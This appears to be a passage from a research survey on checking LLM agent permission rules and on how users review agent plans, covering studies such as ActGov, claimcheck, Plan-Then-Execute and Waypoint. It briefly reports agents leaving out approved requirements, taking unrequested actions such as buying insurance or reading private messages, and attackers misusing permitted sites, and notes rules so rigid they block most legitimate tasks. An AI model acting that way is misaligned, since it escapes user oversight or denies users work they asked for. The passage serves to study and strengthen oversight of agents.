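Another option is to test the rule on examples. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had Claude translate 372 statements about who may do what, such as which staff may read prescriptions, into rules that software can apply. Claude produced a correct rule for 15.3% of the statements with a single prompt, and for 50.3% when it first split each statement into parts and software checked and tested the result.

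Most of that gap comes from statements for which the single prompt produced no rule at all. On the 77 statements that both methods attempted, the single prompt scored 74.0% and the longer process scored 90.9%. Some of the single prompt's errors were dangerous. It left out the ownership condition in three of five statements with wording like "their own records", which would let people open other people's records. It also left out a status condition, such as "pending", in four of nine statements. The longer process included both conditions every time, though these samples are tiny.

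A rule counts as "correct" here if it runs and passes both style checks and its tests. The tests are based on the model's own reading of the statement, so, as with MENTOR's cross-check, the rule and the tests can contain the same misreading. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy suggest using separate models or human reviewers for the rule and the tests.

A solver can go beyond examples and check every case within a simplified description of the agent's situation. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, describe each proposed call with a fixed set of facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. For each safety requirement A, the solver looks for a set of facts r and a decision v such that

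r is possible, the rules give decision v for r, and v violates A.

Any solution is a counterexample, which a model uses to revise the rules. If there is no solution, the rules satisfy A in every case the facts can describe. The proof covers only the requirements someone wrote down. It also assumes the facts are right, but a model fills in some of them during a run by reading text.

Rules can pass this check and still be far too rigid, since a rule that refuses everything never violates a safety requirement. On AgentDyn, the benchmark of unpredictable tasks, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 76.7% of tasks with no rules. With ActGov's rules, which people had also reviewed, it completed 60%, and attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues used rules developed on AgentDojo instead, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of tasks. In a smaller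 test without human review, the agent completed 53.3% of tasks with rules written by DeepSeek and about 30% with rules written by either of two other models.

### Whether the rule means what the user meant

None of these checks compares a rule directly with the request. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, studied this gap in software verification, where a program can provably meet a specification that doesn't match the request. If the specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Their tool has one model translate the specification into plain English without seeing the request, because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to assume that the specification describes sorting. A second model then compares the translation with the request.

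On one set of program specifications, the tool accepted 91.7% of the faithful ones and caught 94.5% of the faulty ones, all of which had passed formal verification. A single model that saw both texts and had the same guidance did worse. The tool's advantage almost disappeared with the strongest judge tested, in a version where the judge also saw the specification. A similar check on Sapien's rules seems feasible, but it would add to the delay and again use models to check a model.

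*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that fully proving a rule matches a request would require showing that both allow the same actions in every situation the agent could reach. Software can work out whether the rule allows an action, but an ordinary-language request may be too vague to determine this until someone decides what counts as "sensitive" or which websites are trusted. Any automatic comparison is therefore probabilistic, and the paper lists the problem as unsolved.

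Most requests to agents are also incomplete. "Pay my Acme invoice" does not cover what to do if there are two invoices, or if the amount is ten times the usual one. *Intent Formalization* (2026) distinguishes working out what an incomplete prompt means from translating a complete text into logic. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) concludes that users must check the specification themselves, because "only they know their intent", and that it should therefore read almost like ordinary language. Sapien's rules mix regular expressions with Python functions, which few users could check.

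## A user who edits and approves the agent's plan

In some agents, a planner drafts a numbered list of steps and the user edits or approves it before work starts, which makes the user a co-author of the plan. Such a list is much easier to read than one of Sapien's rules, and the user knows better than anyone what the request meant. But the draft usually looks finished, and the user has to find what is wrong with it.

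### An experiment with 248 users

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people edit and approve an agent's plan. Each of the 248 participants, recruited online, worked through six everyday tasks with an agent. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, so its success rates are now mainly of historical interest. The tools were simulated, and no real money moved.

The researchers assigned the participants to four groups:

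- 63 people left both the planning and the execution to the agent.
- 61 could edit the plan, which the agent then carried out alone.
- 64 had to take the plan as it was, but supervised each action.
- 60 could edit the plan and also supervised each action.

Users edited the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. They supervised the agent by approving a proposed action, commenting on it so that the agent tried again, or choosing another action by hand.

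People in a pilot study had rated three of the six tasks as riskier: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a TV repair. The planner's drafts for all three had faults, while its drafts for the other tasks (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan) were correct. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a flawed plan from the effect of a risky task.

He and colleagues scored each plan from 1 to 5. A plan scored 5 if it covered every requirement with all the necessary details, 3 or 4 if an action or a detail was wrong, and 2 if it covered the request but broke the format the agent needed. Execution accuracy was the share of runs with a correct result, ignoring harmless extras such as a second flight search. Participants also said, yes or no, whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. The researchers counted that trust as calibrated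 if

(trust = yes and score = 5) or (trust = no and score < 5).

### Two currency trades in one step

In the currency task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. Shortened, the planner's draft was:

1. Log in to the account.
2. Conduct foreign exchange transactions.
   - 2.1 Buy 10,000 euros.
   - 2.2 Sell 5,000 US dollars.

The plan was too rigid, although nothing seems to be missing from it. The agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so it logged in, bought the euros and stopped, but the task needed a third action.

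To repair it, the user could click "split step" at 2.2, which moved the sale into a new main step, and type a heading for that step:

1. Log in to the account.
2. Buy 10,000 euros.
3. Sell 5,000 US dollars.

The agent could then make both trades. The tutorial had explained that each step could hold only one action, yet only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result, and nobody in the other two groups did. Even the people who supervised every action failed, because the plan had no third step where they could have entered the sale.

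A current agent would probably make both trades under one heading, so this fault is largely due to the study's design. It was hard to spot because it lay in how the software would interpret the plan, which the plan's text didn't show.

### When edits helped and when they did harm

The table gives the average plan scores and the share of correct results. Where the two editing groups had different average scores, it shows both.

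| Task | Score before editing | Score after editing | Correct: no involvement | Correct: edited plan | Correct: supervised actions | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
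| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

Editing improved only the currency plan. It made the TV repair plan and all three correct plans worse, and in the alarm task the results got worse too. The correct plans started with the top score, so editing could not have improved them, but a fall from 95% to 75% is large for a task as simple as setting alarms. People used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined.

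Supervision helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, and some of the people watching corrected it. He and colleagues conclude that involving users in execution brings more consistent benefits than involving them in planning. That conclusion depends heavily on this one task, because supervision alone slightly lowered accuracy on four of the others. Averaged over all six tasks, the groups got between 47% and 56% of results right, and the differences were not statistically significant.

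### Trust did not follow the plan's quality

Trust was calibrated in about half of all cases, and being able to edit the plan did not improve that. The plans never changed for the 127 people who couldn't edit them, so we can also work out from the published figures how often they trusted each one. They trusted the flawed plans 87% of the time, the same rate as the correct plans.

The measure has a weakness, because participants judged whether the outcome would be correct but the researchers marked their answers against the plan's score. Someone who trusted the Japan plan counted as well calibrated, although the agent working alone got that task right only 6% of the time. The reverse may have happened with the credit card plan, which scored 3 but led to a correct result in 78% of runs. However, the paper's appendix says the agent could not complete that plan correctly. Participants still don't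 look much better calibrated when their trust is compared with outcomes. In the group with no involvement, between 79% and 94% trusted each plan, while the share of correct results ranged from 0% to 98%.

Seeing the result helped only somewhat. After the currency task, about half of that group still trusted an outcome that was missing one of the two trades. People who were more inclined to trust automation, or who had more experience with automatic assistants, were slightly worse at judging results. Involvement also made the work feel more demanding and left participants less confident.

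He and colleagues think the plans were persuasive because they were orderly and covered most of the request. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The bonus was only five pence for each good plan or correct result, so people might check the plans more carefully when their own money is involved.

### Plan review with current agents

Professional developers using newer agents describe similar habits. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, nine of them at large companies, who used tools such as Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Six said they skimmed plans, limited their time on them or approved them with little or no review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to check the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the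 resulting code line by line. That seems sensible when mistakes are reversible, but it would not work for an agent that sends payments.

Felder and colleagues also cite a deployment of HULA, a coding system that requires engineers to approve a plan before it writes code. The engineers approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated. Either good plans or careless reviewers could explain that figure.

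Waypoint is meant to make review easier. It marks the assumptions in a plan and shows the evidence for each, or what would follow if it were false. Users can comment on a single passage, reject an assumption or add a test that the finished work must pass. Sixteen participants, mostly working developers and students, each planned two features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol.

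With Waypoint, more of the participants' requests were about what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer were about the plan's presentation. Reviews took longer. Participants also reported feeling more in control and more willing to accept the agent's intended work, but the 2025 study is a reason not to treat such feelings as evidence that a plan is sound.

### What approval does in two products

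According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's plan mode lets the model read files and run commands to explore a project, but not edit the source code. The model then presents a plan, which the user can edit in a text editor, send back for revision, or approve. The two main approval options let the user either review each of the model's edits or switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

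The software blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. Approval ends plan mode and switches the session to the chosen permission mode. Anthropic's description of this step doesn't include any check of later actions against the approved plan. Auto mode's reviewer blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, but an agent can stay within the request while ignoring the agreed way of doing it. The plan therefore appears to be advisory after approval. Practitioners told Felder and colleagues the same, and one had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some of them out.

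Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, is held to part of the plan its user approves. In "Manually approve" mode, the agent proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use and its approach. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that any website not on the list needs separate approval, so the approved plan works as an allowlist of sites. The guide also says that the agent will not deviate from the plan without asking, but does not explain whether software enforces this or it depends on the model's own compliance. The guide is also inconsistent about how often the agent asks for approval in this mode. It says in one place that the agent pauses before every action and in another that it acts independently once the user has approved the plan.

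Even if the plan limits the agent to a list of sites, an attacker can still misuse a permitted site, as happened in the tests of COBRA. Claude in Chrome also has limits that don't depend on the plan, including a ban on purchases and permanent deletions.

Neither product asks for a plan by default. Claude Code now normally starts in auto mode, and Anthropic says the browser agent's side panel starts in a similar mode. GitHub Copilot and Gemini Deep Research also show plans. According to *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), their users mostly review the plan and request changes by chat.

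### Whose rules the software enforces

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) looked at this more broadly in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewing 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. Two researchers independently classified a random 20% of the papers and systems and agreed on a scheme. One then classified the rest, and the other made spot checks. For the products, they relied on public documents such as manuals and incident reports.

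Fourteen of the 21 products let someone write rules for the agent. For each set of rules, Wang and colleagues recorded who writes it, what form it takes, and what makes the agent comply. Compliance may depend on the agent's own model obeying the text, a second model, code hooked into the agent's software, a separate rule engine, or the operating system. They conclude that who writes a rule predicts how it is enforced. Users' rules tend to remain text that the model is asked to obey, while developers' rules tend to be enforced by software.

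Their own table supports a weaker version of this. It lists four sets of user-written rules in products. Two are instruction files, for Claude Code and the code editor Cursor, and depend on the model to obey them. Software enforces the other two, which are a list of blocked commands in Claude Code and the permission flags in GitHub's command-line agent. One add-on supplies another set of text rules, so three of the five sets depend on the model.

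The form of the rule seems to matter more than its author. Software can apply a list of commands whoever wrote it, but it can't directly apply a paragraph of English. Users mostly write English and developers mostly write configuration files or code, which would produce the pattern that Wang and colleagues found. It would also explain why an approved plan, usually a page of prose, constrains the agent so little. In a Claude in Chrome plan, the list of websites is the part that software could most easily check.

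### What only the user knows

Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved because requests leave out information that no model can supply. They cite a study in which coding agents' task success improved by up to 74% when they could ask the user questions. Their other main argument is that most products already rely on people, with 15 of the 21 asking for approval during a run. This is weaker evidence, because companies' choices don't show that approval works. Wang and colleagues also found no product in which a model checked actions against the user's request, but Claude Code's auto mode now does roughly that.

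The interviews for Waypoint include good examples of missing knowledge. One practitioner received a plan that depended on a connection the company's network did not allow, a restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". These cases support asking the user specific questions during planning, as COBRA does, more than they support showing the user a finished plan, because a user who reads a plausible plan may not notice that it conflicts with something they know.

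### What repeated requests do to attention

Approving one plan should be less tiring than approving dozens of actions, but users often face both. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about learning, from repeated confirmations, to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" instead of discussing the plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Tools that learn from past approvals could therefore infer trust that users don't have.

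*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

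Fatigue is only part of the explanation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an August 2026 experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent for a day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. A third group first wrote four rules, one each for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. For each rule, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never", and the software enforced their choice.

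| Group | Approval requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Decided every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Model decided some actions | 10.0 | 54% |
| Wrote rules first | 10.9 | 40% |

The people with the most requests to answer blocked the most. Their decisions took less than two and a half minutes in total, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people decide after a full day of prompts. Some of the approved actions may have been welcome, since a traveller might want the insurance. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers separately, after the random assignment had ended.

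Unlike users of an instruction file, the rule-writers had rules that software applied. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision with them. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when asked. They reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups did.
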